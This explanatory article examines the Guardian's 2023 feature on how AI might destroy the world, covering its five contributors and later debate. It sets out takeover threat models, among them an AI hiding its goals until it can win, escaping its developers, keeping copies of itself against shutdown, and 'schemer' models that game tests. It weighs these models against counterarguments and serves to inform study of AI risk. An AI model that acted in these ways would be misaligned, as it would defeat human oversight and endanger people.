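# The Guardian's "Five ways AI might destroy the world" (2023): its scenarios, contributors and reception

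## What the Guardian published and whom it asked

"Five ways AI might destroy the world" is a feature by the journalist Steve Rose that the British newspaper the Guardian published in early July 2023. Rose asked five people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) or AI policy how an AI catastrophe would happen if there were one. Each gave a short first-person answer. The five were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); Brittany Smith, a policy specialist who had spent ten years at Google and its parent company; Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California; Ajeya Cotra, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy; and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal.

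This account of the contributors' positions is based on their own writings and on other people's commentary, not on the Guardian's text. There is little commentary. AI Authority's *5 Ways AI May Destroy Humanity*, an email newsletter from about 10 July 2023, includes a line each from Tegmark, Yudkowsky and Bengio, then mentions "several other theories" without attributing them. This provides independent confirmation for three of the five contributors, but none for Smith or Cotra.

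The five contributors partly disagree about which of the following to fear, so the terms need defining. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. A war that killed a hundred million people but left the rest able to rebuild would be horrific, but it would not be an existential catastrophe. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at almost every cognitive task.

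Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI pursues and what its makers or users intended. The Week's *AI*, an explainer on worst-case scenarios, gives the example of a system that is told to solve climate change and decides that the fastest way to stop carbon emissions is to eliminate people. An instrumental goal is one, such as staying in operation, that an AI pursues because it helps achieve another goal. In the standard example, a machine's only goal is to make paperclips. Power and survival are not goals in themselves, but the machine can't make paperclips if it is switched off, and can make few without metal and electricity, so it has reason to stay on and gather resources. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay to which the Guardian's headline can be traced, Yudkowsky points out that such a system could hurt people without hating them, because they were in the way or useful as raw material.

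Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm. The AI may be doing exactly what its user wants, so even a complete solution to misalignment would not help.

### The two warnings of spring 2023

In mid-March 2023, a few months before Rose asked his question, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns from enormous quantities of text how to produce more of it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose president is Tegmark, followed with a letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to include all the key players and to be verifiable by outsiders, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, the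 laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors were to check compliance. Other work on AI could continue.

The worries in this pause letter include propaganda, the automation of jobs "including the fulfilling ones", nonhuman minds that might one day replace us, and loss of control over civilisation. People could sign it whether they cared only about extinction or mostly about jobs. The first footnote cites both the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues about the dangers of ever larger language models.

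Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories to the letter on 29 March, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and by 5 May the Future of Life Institute had 27,565 signatures. The early count may be unreliable because the letter leaked onto social media before its planned release, and pranksters or people with worse motives added the names of people who had never signed. The institute acknowledged this two days later in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), where it also said that not all the real signatories agreed with everything in the text. The pause that the letter called for did not happen.

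The second warning was a single sentence of 22 words, the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published on 30 May. Its signatories declare that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement made news because of who signed it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Leaders from Meta had not signed.

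Altman had not signed the pause letter, complaining that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) remarked that the 22-word Statement on AI Risk, which he did sign, hardly offered more nuance. A plainer difference is that the pause letter called for a six-month pause by Altman's company, while the statement called for no particular action from anyone. The statement is therefore good evidence that the people building these systems were willing to call extinction a serious possibility, but very weak evidence about what they would give up to avoid it.

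Neither text explains how the extinction would come about. The pause letter poses its largest fears as questions, and the Center for AI Safety said its sentence was meant to make severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts shared the concern. This left that question to journalists. In June the news agency AFP asked how machines were supposed to wipe out humanity, in an article that the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo ran as *Will AI really destroy humanity?*. It quoted Bengio telling an event that month that we would be "in trouble" once machines had a goal of self-preservation. Rose asked much the same question a few weeks later, and the Guardian's feature differed mainly in giving all its space to the people who proposed the scenarios.

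### The five contributors

Tegmark and Bengio signed both public warnings. Tegmark was president of the Future of Life Institute, which ran the first one. A professor of physics at MIT, he had also written a popular book on the long-term future of AI, *Life 3.0* (2017). Bengio was the founder and scientific director of Mila, Quebec's AI institute, and is a co-author of the standard textbook on deep learning, the technique behind systems such as GPT-4. The Center for AI Safety counted him and Hinton as the two most cited computer scientists. The early list of signatories included false names, but Mila itself announced Bengio's signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023).

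Yudkowsky did not join the first campaign because he thought it too timid. In an article for Time magazine at the end of March, he argued that six months was too short and that the halt should have no end date, since working out how to align a superintelligence might take decades. MIRI was not united on this, as its executive director, Nate Soares, did sign the pause letter. In July the Spectator published *Should we fear AI?* (Phillips and Yudkowsky, 2023), a discussion between Yudkowsky, whom it introduced as MIRI's head of research, and James W. Phillips, who had advised the British prime minister on science and technology. By the month of the Guardian feature, Yudkowsky's views had an audience well beyond the specialist forums where he had developed them.

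Cotra's work was less public. At Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, she had tried to estimate when AI might become powerful enough to transform society, and she later directed grants for technical research on catastrophic risks, according to *Ajeya Cotra*, a profile by Redwood Research, an AI safety group on whose board she has served. She led the funder's whole technical AI safety programme in 2024 and contributed to the strategy for its AI giving in 2025. She has since joined METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR's *Ajeya Cotra* lists her on its technical staff, where she assesses "loss-of-control risks", meaning the danger that people lose the ability to direct or stop advanced systems.

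Smith is the hardest of the five to place in a camp. She began at Alphabet, Google's parent company, working on issues such as online extremism and child safety. She later moved to DeepMind, where she ran partnerships and public outreach and worked on human rights, racial justice and AI policy, according to Data & Society's *Brittany Smith*. She then became policy director of Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, often critically. After that she joined AI2050, a programme of the philanthropy Schmidt Futures that funds research on beneficial AI. The Org's *Brittany Smith*, a career listing, adds an associate fellowship at Cambridge University's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence but gives no dates for it. Her career up to 2023 combined industry experience with years of work on human rights and the social effects of AI, and it is a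 better guide to her place in the feature than her current job. She is now head of UK policy and partnerships at OpenAI, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Brittany Smith*, so readers today may take her for a company voice.

Neither Smith nor Cotra is among the prominent signatories the Future of Life Institute listed with the pause letter. Either may still have signed it, because that list is only a sample of the full one the institute keeps online.

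### Who was in the room

The five contributors are two university scientists, a theorist of machine intelligence, a grant-maker and a policy specialist. Their published views also vary. Tegmark and Yudkowsky worry most about an AI that outclasses humanity. Cotra has written about a slower process, in which people come to depend on AI until they cannot compete without it. Bengio emphasizes misuse, and Smith is among those who start from the harm AI systems already do to people. This range is wider than either of the spring warnings suggests, and a reader who thought of AI risk only as a machine rebelling would have found at least three other risks.

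None of the five contributors was known for holding that extinction by AI is not a real risk, though that view had eminent defenders in 2023. One was Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that his name was missing from the Statement on AI Risk. The three laureates had helped create the same technology but had reached opposite conclusions about where it might lead, and the feature presented Bengio's side of that disagreement.

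The Guardian also included nobody then working at an AI company. Tegmark, Bengio, Yudkowsky and Cotra held posts at universities or non-profits, and Smith had left Alphabet. This is odd, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the May statement warning about extinction. Somebody from one of those companies could have explained what its staff were doing to prevent the scenarios, or why they kept building the systems anyway. All five contributors had made their careers in North America or Britain, although professors at Chinese universities had also signed the statement.

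This is partly a result of the question, which assumes that AI might destroy the world. A convinced sceptic could only object to that premise. The Guardian could have collected five scenarios from five experts whether nine in ten researchers in the field feared extinction or only one in ten did. Readers can learn from the feature what the worried experts have in mind and how far they differ, but not how many of their colleagues agree.

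The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics, later also went to five experts, but it asked them whether AI poses an existential risk. Three said no. The article had first mentioned Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI leads to human extinction within thirty years. Both publications hand-picked their experts, so "three out of five" does not show that 60% of the profession would say no. But when the question allowed the answer no, a majority of the five experts disagreed with the Guardian's premise. Articles about worst-case scenarios can also include doubters. The Week's explainer turned to highly sceptical experts directly after describing its scenarios.

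### The headline

The Guardian headed these five answers with a line from one of them, in which everyone on Earth falls over dead in the same second. Yudkowsky had written nearly the same words a year earlier in *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's or broader, would prove lethal. He posted the list on the online forum LessWrong on 5 June 2022. Under its second point, he compares losing a conflict with a very powerful AI to a world in which everybody "suddenly falls over dead within the same second". MIRI's edition of the essay has a newer introduction, which mentions the Statement on AI Risk, but the line was already in the 2022 text. AI Impacts, a group that researches the long-term effects of AI, quotes it from that text and calls it "a particularly dramatic picture". The group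 disputes it, arguing that an AI which killed everyone would also lose the people who keep its machines running.

In the essay, Yudkowsky uses this scene as a lower limit, writing that defeat by an AI looks "at least as deadly as" it. The sentence comes at the end of a sketch of how an AI might get the means to kill. Quoted alone, the scene reads more like a forecast, including its timing.

The headline also fits the other four contributors badly, because it reflects only the most sudden of the five positions. A gradual slide into dependence would not kill everyone in the same second, and misuse would have a culprit and might leave survivors. Present harms are already happening to particular people, most of whom will live through them, so the headline is close to the opposite of what somebody with Smith's background would choose to stress. Even Tegmark, whose position is nearest to Yudkowsky's,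 doubts that anyone can predict the method, according to AI Authority's summary. He observed that a species going extinct often has no idea "why or how".

The newsletter may show the same tilt. Its writer picked out Tegmark, Yudkowsky and Bengio for the "most thought provoking responses" and did not name the two contributors whose concerns are furthest from a sudden end of the world. But one newsletter is weak evidence, and Bengio's inclusion for his concern about misuse is slight evidence against a tilt.

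## Extinction by a more capable AI: Tegmark and Yudkowsky

Tegmark and Yudkowsky both think that human extinction is the likely result if people build an AI far more capable than themselves before learning to align it. Ten weeks before the feature appeared, Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, asked Time magazine's readers to imagine a large asteroid heading for Earth, which half of all astronomers gave at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. You might expect a mission to deflect it. Tegmark wrote that half of AI researchers had given AI the same odds in a recent survey, but that the most influential responses had been denial, mockery and resignation.

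His figure has held up fairly well. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) cites a later survey of 2,778 researchers, in which between 37.8% and 51.4% saw at least a 10% chance of consequences as serious as human extinction, so "half" is at the top of the range. The comparison with astronomers is weaker. Astronomers would calculate their 10% from a measured orbit, and a few more weeks of observation would move it towards zero or certainty. The AI researchers were giving opinions about a machine nobody had built, and knowing how to build AI systems doesn't make someone good at forecasting what those systems will do decades later. The survey is a good reason to take the question seriously, but it doesn't measure the risk.

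### Competence instead of malice

Tegmark's central claim is that a superintelligence would be dangerous because of its competence. It would not have to hate anyone or even be conscious. He points out that people drove the West African black rhino to extinction without being "rhino-haters". They were smarter than the rhinos and had other uses for the animals' habitat and horns. He expects human extinction to happen the same way, as a "banal side effect" of whatever the AI was trying to do.

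The argument assumes that AI becomes more capable than people, that its goals differ from ours, and that we cannot stop it. The rhino example illustrates what happens when all three are true, but it is little evidence that they will be. People design and train AI and run its power supply, so they have opportunities that rhinos never had to prevent their own extinction.

Tegmark defends each premise separately. He argues that intelligence is information processing, and that it makes no difference whether carbon atoms in a brain or silicon atoms in a chip do it. Once an AI can do AI research, it can design a better AI, which can design a better one still. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Physics limits how much computing a lump of matter can do, but Tegmark puts that limit at about a quadrillion quintillion times the state of the art in 2023.

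He expects a superintelligence with almost any open-ended goal to have the instrumental goals described earlier. A system that instead answers one question and then stops has much less use for survival or resources.

Tegmark's argument that people won't stop it was mostly about the companies. The conventional wisdom had once been that developers of powerful AI should not teach it to write code, connect it to the internet, let outsiders build on it or start a race, but by April 2023 the industry had done all four. Tegmark thought the companies' leaders meant well but that "no player can pause alone". He still did not think the situation was hopeless.

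### Why Yudkowsky expects no second chance

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* shares these premises and draws harsher conclusions from them. Its first item is about AlphaZero, which surpassed what people had learned about Go after about a day of playing against itself. He concludes that human ability does not limit AI, and that AI may advance past it too quickly for people to react. He also thinks that a sufficiently capable AI with almost any means of influencing the world could soon gain powers that did not depend on human infrastructure. In his view, people couldn't prepare for its moves because it would exploit facts they did not know, much as someone in the thirteenth century could study a correct design for an air conditioner and still not understand why cold air came out.

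AlphaZero is good evidence that machines can surpass human skill, but weak evidence about how quickly an AI could turn intelligence into physical power. Go is a convenient example because it has fixed rules, and a program can easily play millions of games and find out immediately who won. Learning from factories and laboratories is slower and more expensive.

Yudkowsky expects no warning because an AI that understood its situation would have a reason to hide its goals. If it misbehaved while it was still weak, its developers would retrain it or switch it off, so it would do better to look aligned until it could win. Some failures may also be impossible to observe in advance, because an AI can only face a real choice about whether to overthrow its makers once it is strong enough to do so. He therefore pictures everyone dying at once, before humanity learns that it is in a conflict.

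It is also why he thinks the first serious attempt at alignment must succeed. He doesn't claim that alignment is impossible, and guesses that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But scientists normally get to such a textbook by failing many times, and the first failure with a dangerous enough system would kill everyone who could have learned from it. Developers can test weaker systems safely, but he expects that the results won't carry over to stronger ones. His example is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans eventually invented contraception. Yudkowsky concedes that this is the only known case of such a process producing general intelligence.

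Yudkowsky would accept an AGI that completed some enormously useful task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so the objection that nobody can align an AI perfectly with human values doesn't address his concern. He doubts that anyone is on course to build an AGI that leaves any survivors. He also doesn't think a careful developer could solve this by waiting, since he expects five other groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first group gaining that ability.

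### The 2025 book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, they write, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review for the website Lawfare, summarises their argument. Engineers "grow" a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers how it will behave. Training it to succeed makes it act as though it wants to succeed, much as a chess program defends its queen. But it may end up pursuing something strange, just as evolution favoured organisms that survived and reproduced but produced a species that craves ice cream. In a war with such an AI, Yudkowsky and Soares say, humanity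 would resemble a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army.

The book's main difference from *AGI Ruin*, in which Yudkowsky complained that nobody had a plan, is that it proposes one. It calls for an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site, quotes Yudkowsky and his co-author, Nate Soares, as saying that "the situation is not hopeless", since people can still prevent superintelligence from being created.

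Three chapters tell the story of an AI called Sable, which escapes its developers and takes over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares do not present this as a forecast. In *One Extinction Scenario*, a page on the book's website, they explain that any one path is unlikely because it depends on so many guesses, but that many paths lead to extinction. Similarly, you can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner without predicting its moves. But this reasoning applies to Sable only if the AI's advantage over humans is just as large, which the critics dispute.

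Kraus thinks the story makes things too easy for Sable. Its developers do no real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt it uncritically, and nobody suspects an AI even after it has caused a disaster. He also doubts the comparison with evolution, which had no engineers to pause it, check the results and make changes. His best point is that Yudkowsky and Soares's "first try" argument assumes a sharp divide between AIs weak enough to study safely and AIs strong enough to kill everyone, without making clear why. If capabilities grow in small steps, each generation of AI could help to align the next, and a failure along the way might be terrible but survivable. But people might still not notice which step is dangerous.

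The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* identifies another assumption that the book hardly defends, that any superintelligence built soon would be able to develop and pursue long-term goals. If people could build one that only answered questions honestly, much of the case would not apply to that machine, though somebody else might still build one that pursued long-term goals.

### Can an AI do without people?

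Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues directly attacked the species analogy in the magazine Noema in the same month as the Guardian feature. Three of the four were at Mila, Bengio's institute, and the fourth was at Google. They deny that intelligence decides which species survive. In the Late Devonian period, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction that wiped out three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

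This shows that a species can wipe out others without being intelligent, but not that being far more intelligent is no advantage, which a reply to Tegmark would need to show. The plants are a good example of his "banal side effect", since they killed without malice or any goal. Richards and colleagues object more effectively that they know of no nonhuman species that drove a less intelligent one extinct, so the analogy rests on the single case of humans.

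Their objection about supply chains is much stronger. People mine the metals, build the chips, run the power stations and lay the cables. The authors argue that a superintelligence would presumably see that it needed people and try to preserve humanity, because we are "as fundamental to AI's existence as oxygen-producing plants are to ours". It could regard people as superfluous only if the whole chain ran without them. Automating the chain would take a long time, partly because robots improve more slowly than software, and each major step would be a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. Any decision to give an AI control of weapons would also be a checkpoint.

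Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this argument and reject it. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation.) They divide the checkpoints into those before a superintelligence exists and those after. They argue that people could not rely on the later ones, because a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at planning and persuasion. It could earn money, manipulate people, break into systems and keep copies of itself in case someone tried to switch it off. For the earlier checkpoints to work, people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then agree not to. New abilities have often surprised developers, and no leading laboratory joined the pause that the 2023 letter asked for.

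The argument about the earlier checkpoints is convincing and rests on past events, but the argument about the later ones proves less than Swoboda and colleagues suggest. An AI that gets its way through money and persuasion still needs people to run the mines and power stations, so it would have a strong reason to keep many of those workers alive. That dependence wouldn't protect everyone, and the AI might still be in charge, which could well be an existential catastrophe by the definition used here.

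AI Impacts' objection to the sudden-death image rests on the same dependence. The chips that AI runs on last about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, and much of the knowledge is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job. A clever AI might manage without those engineers, but it couldn't be sure without practising, and people would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. An AI with long-term goals would therefore have reason to wait. One without them might not care about surviving, but it would also have less reason to seize the world's resources.

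A reader commenting under that post agrees that a power-seeking AI would need people for more than zero days, but says the interesting question is how many more. *AGI Ruin* contains a similar answer, because Yudkowsky assumes that the AI makes itself independent of human infrastructure before it strikes. The objection therefore adds a condition to his scenario but does not refute it. This condition makes "no warning" harder to believe, since replacing the world's industry is difficult to hide.

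An AI may not need to hide this, however. Companies already have strong reasons to automate mines, factories and chip plants. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year, and Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* expects AI to direct human workers first and robot factories later. On this view, the checkpoints would look like good economic news, and an AI wouldn't have to infiltrate chip factories because their owners would have asked it to run them. This is the best answer to both objections, although it replaces a surprise attack with a gradual handover, which is closer to Cotra's position.

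Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs with only human-level ability could defeat humanity if they quickly came to rival it in numbers and resources. We would worry about a huge population of skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, and AIs would not be much safer just because they lack bodies.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, also raises the dependence problem. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but possible. The AI would need to have extinction as an objective, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep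 operating without human support. Vermeer adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. This counts against Tegmark's idea of extinction as a side effect but does not rule it out, because the team studied known dangers, whereas Tegmark is worried about an AI remaking the planet for its own purposes.

### What had changed by late 2026

The capability premise has shifted most. In 2023 Richards and colleagues accepted the possibility of superintelligence only for the sake of argument, noting that AI models made things up and sometimes failed at basic causal reasoning. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, written two years later, Sable starts out able to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the most famous open questions in mathematics. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved another of the seven by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids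 move, can break down, as reported in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. It is now hard to maintain that machines cannot outdo people at the most demanding intellectual work. But the proof is not evidence that an AI could run an economy, which also requires physical things such as mines and spare parts.

The premise about goals has changed less. It has become harder to object that AI systems are tools without goals, because companies are deliberately building agents that pursue objectives with little supervision. Vermeer noted that by 2025 developers had also seen AI with a capacity for scheming and deception, which makes Yudkowsky's worry about hidden goals more concrete. It is also mildly encouraging, because he feared that people would see such problems too late, and they have seen this one early. Nobody has tested whether alignment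 methods that work on today's systems will still work on one that could defeat us, and according to Yudkowsky, nobody can do so safely.

The most useful evidence on physical dependence comes from Cotra, another of the Guardian's contributors. Her *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) proposed as a milestone a population of AIs that could survive and grow indefinitely without any humans. She thinks this seems to be a requirement for an AI to carry out full extinction, which largely concedes the point made by Richards and colleagues and by AI Impacts. But in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Timothy B. Lee in the first half of 2026, she thought self-sufficient AI more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars, gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years.

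Cotra and Lee agreed about much of the present situation. Manufacturers were already making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots were not yet very useful. Cotra suspected that this was mainly because of their "brains", in which case progress in AI could fix it quickly. Lee put more weight on their bodies. Robot hands lack the touch and precision of human ones, and a robot that has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow can't replace a worker. Six years earlier he had seen delivery robots that seemed ready to be everywhere, and they still aren't. He also suspected that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart it. Cotra replied that companies would train AI on the industry's unwritten knowledge because it was profitable, and that more capable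 systems would learn the rest by trial and error.

Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people were still needed to keep the existing AI systems running, and Lee agreed. If that is roughly right, an AI that killed everyone in 2026 would soon stop working. Cotra wants researchers to track how many people AI needs as the number falls, because the danger could become serious well before it reaches zero. Once an AI needs only a few thousand people, it might be able to coerce them or find enough volunteers.

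Cotra thinks a superintelligence might skip robots by inventing some radically different technology, which is close to what Yudkowsky has always expected. Lee thinks that could take decades. Neither can settle this with a careful estimate. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that almost nobody is working out how long AIs of a given ability would need to develop a particular technology, or what resources they would need. Until somebody does, there is very little support for Yudkowsky's confidence that the AI would win quickly, or for any confidence that it would be slow.

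## Dependence and misuse: Cotra and Bengio

In Cotra's scenario, people hand over their work to AI, and later their decisions, because each handover benefits them, and eventually they cannot take them back without losing too much. This does not require an AI to win quickly or to attack anyone. She calls the end point the obsolescence regime, a world in which people and institutions that do not rely on AI cannot compete. She wrote about it on Planned Obsolescence, a blog that she and the journalist Kelsey Piper started in spring 2023. Her first post, *What we're doing here*, described a possible future in which AI makes all the most important decisions.

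### From assistant to decision-maker

In *AIs accelerating AI research* (2023), Cotra called the usual picture of an intelligence explosion "probably too all-or-nothing". In that picture, humans do all the AI research until somebody builds a superintelligence, which then does all of it. GPT-4 could already write code, suggest experiments and help find bugs, and several researchers she knew were delegating simple tasks to such models. When ChatGPT went down for six hours, one researcher put off coding until it came back.

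Cotra expected this delegation to accelerate. Help from existing models makes the next generation a little easier to build. That generation can handle harder tasks, so researchers delegate more to it, and its successor arrives sooner. If this continues for long enough without a fundamental obstacle, AIs end up doing all the work of designing AIs, and she thought the full obsolescence regime would probably follow soon afterwards. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a human, which nominally equals the labour of a million people. Experiments also need time and computing power, so progress would speed up by far less than a million times, but the human researchers would hardly matter.

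Models were a long way from this in early 2023. Cotra explained why in *Accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded that March. Models did well on exam questions but badly on long series of easy steps. A person filling in a web form gets each click right about 99.99% of the time, while models did many things with 80 or 90% accuracy. Signing up for a web service might take 20 such steps. A person would almost always succeed, but a model that gets each step right 90% of the time and can't recover from a mistake would succeed about 12% of the time ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$), too rarely for anyone to depend on it for much. Cotra did not know how soon developers would fix this, and thought AI that could transform society might be a few years away or more than fifteen.

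Outside the AI laboratories, the pressure comes from competitors. If one bank's AI judges loan applications in seconds and makes fewer bad loans than human staff would, a rival that insists on human judgment will lose customers until it adopts AI too or closes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how reliance on AI could spread this way from emails and administrative work to critical decisions. Eventually people could not remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking a collapse, much as they could not shut off the power grid without immense harm. A country that took AI out of its armed forces would endanger its security.

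This path therefore needs no surprise attack. The off switch might work the whole time, and people would still not press it because their livelihoods would depend on the machines. Nobody would have to make an obvious mistake, since the bank manager who gives in may be right that the alternative is bankruptcy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes both a gradual handover and a sudden hostile takeover among the ways humanity might lose control for good.

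Cotra worries that as people gradually lost control to AIs, nobody would know whether the AIs reliably did what people wanted. If they did, losing control would not have to be a disaster, and humanity might live comfortably with AIs serving it well.

### Trusting a system that nobody can check

Cotra compares humanity to an orphaned eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. In 80,000 Hours' account, the child has to choose based on an interview or work trial, without references. Some candidates are honest, but others will behave well only while the child is watching.

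Cotra describes three kinds of AI model a developer might end up with. "Saints" care about doing what people really want. "Sycophants" want approval, even if they get it by doing things people would object to. "Schemers" have aims of their own and please people for as long as that helps. All three would do about equally well in training, so the developer can't tell from good results which kind it has built. Safety tests have the same weakness, because a model that recognises a test can give the answers its developers want.

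Correcting bad behaviour may not help. In one of Cotra's examples, a model copies the tests that its developers run on its code and writes a program that passes only those tests. The developers reward it, then discover the trick and penalise it. Afterwards it writes proper code, which it might do either because it has learned not to cheat or because it has learned to cheat more carefully. Some people think that rewarding deception by mistake even once in 10,000 times would give deceptive models an advantage. Others compare the model to a child who sometimes gets away with eating too many sweets and still grows up honest. Cotra didn't know who was right and wanted experiments to find out.

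Dependence and deception are each much less frightening alone, because people could switch off a deceptive AI they did not need and could live with depending on an honest one.

### What Cotra proposed in 2023

Cotra mainly wanted companies to stop training bigger models, which she told 80,000 Hours mattered more than keeping existing models from acting as agents. She argued that a model trained on an enormous number of stories about people pursuing goals needs only a small push to pursue goals itself, and that once the model exists, it is very hard to stop everyone from giving it that push. She also wanted something to force the laboratories to develop safety tests that would persuade a sceptic, though she said she did not know what such tests would look like.

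She also suggested separating the AI that makes plans from the AI that carries them out, and acting only on plans that make sense to people. This deals with dependence more directly than her other proposals, but it would also put companies at the greatest competitive disadvantage, because waiting for somebody to understand each plan would make them slower than rivals that don't wait.

Piper wrote the blog's response to the pause letter, so it is not good evidence of Cotra's view. In *Is it time for a pause?*, Piper (2023) wanted AI development to slow down immediately but was unsure that a six-month pause would help. OpenAI may have been the only company able to train a model larger than GPT-4 in that time, and its competitors could have used the six months to catch up. Piper preferred outside audits of each new generation of models. She thought the most important pause would come when the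 next model might make humans entirely obsolete, and that it should last as long as necessary.

Cotra was less pessimistic than her scenario suggests. By March 2023 she expected powerful AI sooner than she had in 2020, but she told 80,000 Hours that she thought extinction less likely than she had when she was most worried. The public had reacted more cautiously than she expected, and she now saw more promising options for alignment research.

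### How quickly would institutions give in?

A technology can exist for a long time before hospitals and courts rely on it. *AI as Normal Technology*, a paper co-written by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, distinguishes the invention of AI methods from their spread through society, and argues that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical areas. The most disruptive technologies may also require new laws and social norms, and differently organised firms. A related obstacle, which Cotra and Narayanan discussed in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, is that self-driving cars and travel-booking agents have to learn from real-world failures. That takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

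This is a good reason to expect hospitals and courts to become dependent slowly. It is a weaker objection to Cotra's account of AI research, where developers use their own systems and a failed experiment usually hurts nobody. They could both be right for some years, with AI transforming the laboratories while most institutions carried on much as before. But they would still disagree about whether automated AI research would lead "soon afterwards", as Cotra says, to an economy in which people can't compete.

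There is now some evidence about the speed of the first part. In January 2026 Cotra published forecasts of what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. With ten months still to go, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her software engineering forecasts already seemed "much too conservative". She was relying on METR's measure of a task's difficulty, the time a human expert would take to complete it. Long tasks usually have many steps, so progress on this measure suggests that models were overcoming the weakness she had described in 2023. This progress doesn't show how many institutions could no longer manage without them.

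People who accept the premise about capability don't always accept its implications. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a group of people who expected AI to match the best human experts at everything within five years. Eight out of ten of them also thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she asked some of them about this afterwards, they quickly backed away from the definition of AGI the moderator had given them. Under that definition, they would have had to explain why an employer would hire a person for any of the new jobs.

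In an interview with Rob Wiblin in October 2025, Cotra said that society needed better ways to spot trouble early and rules that would make AI companies more open. She also wanted a plan for using AIs to work on the problems that AI creates. Using AI labour makes sense if human researchers are too slow to keep up, but it also means relying on AI systems to make other AI systems trustworthy, when people may not be able to tell whether the systems doing that work can be trusted.

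### Bengio's two routes to a rogue AI

Bengio's scenario starts with people who want to kill. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, published on 22 May 2023, he defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity. He first argues that such a system is possible. Like Tegmark, he thinks a machine could be as intelligent as a brain. A computer that learned as well as a person would then surpass people, because it could copy itself, combine what all its copies had learned and read the whole internet. Developers already know how to train AI systems to pursue goals. A superintelligence whose goals did not guarantee human well-being could cause a catastrophe, though Bengio adds that it would not necessarily do so.

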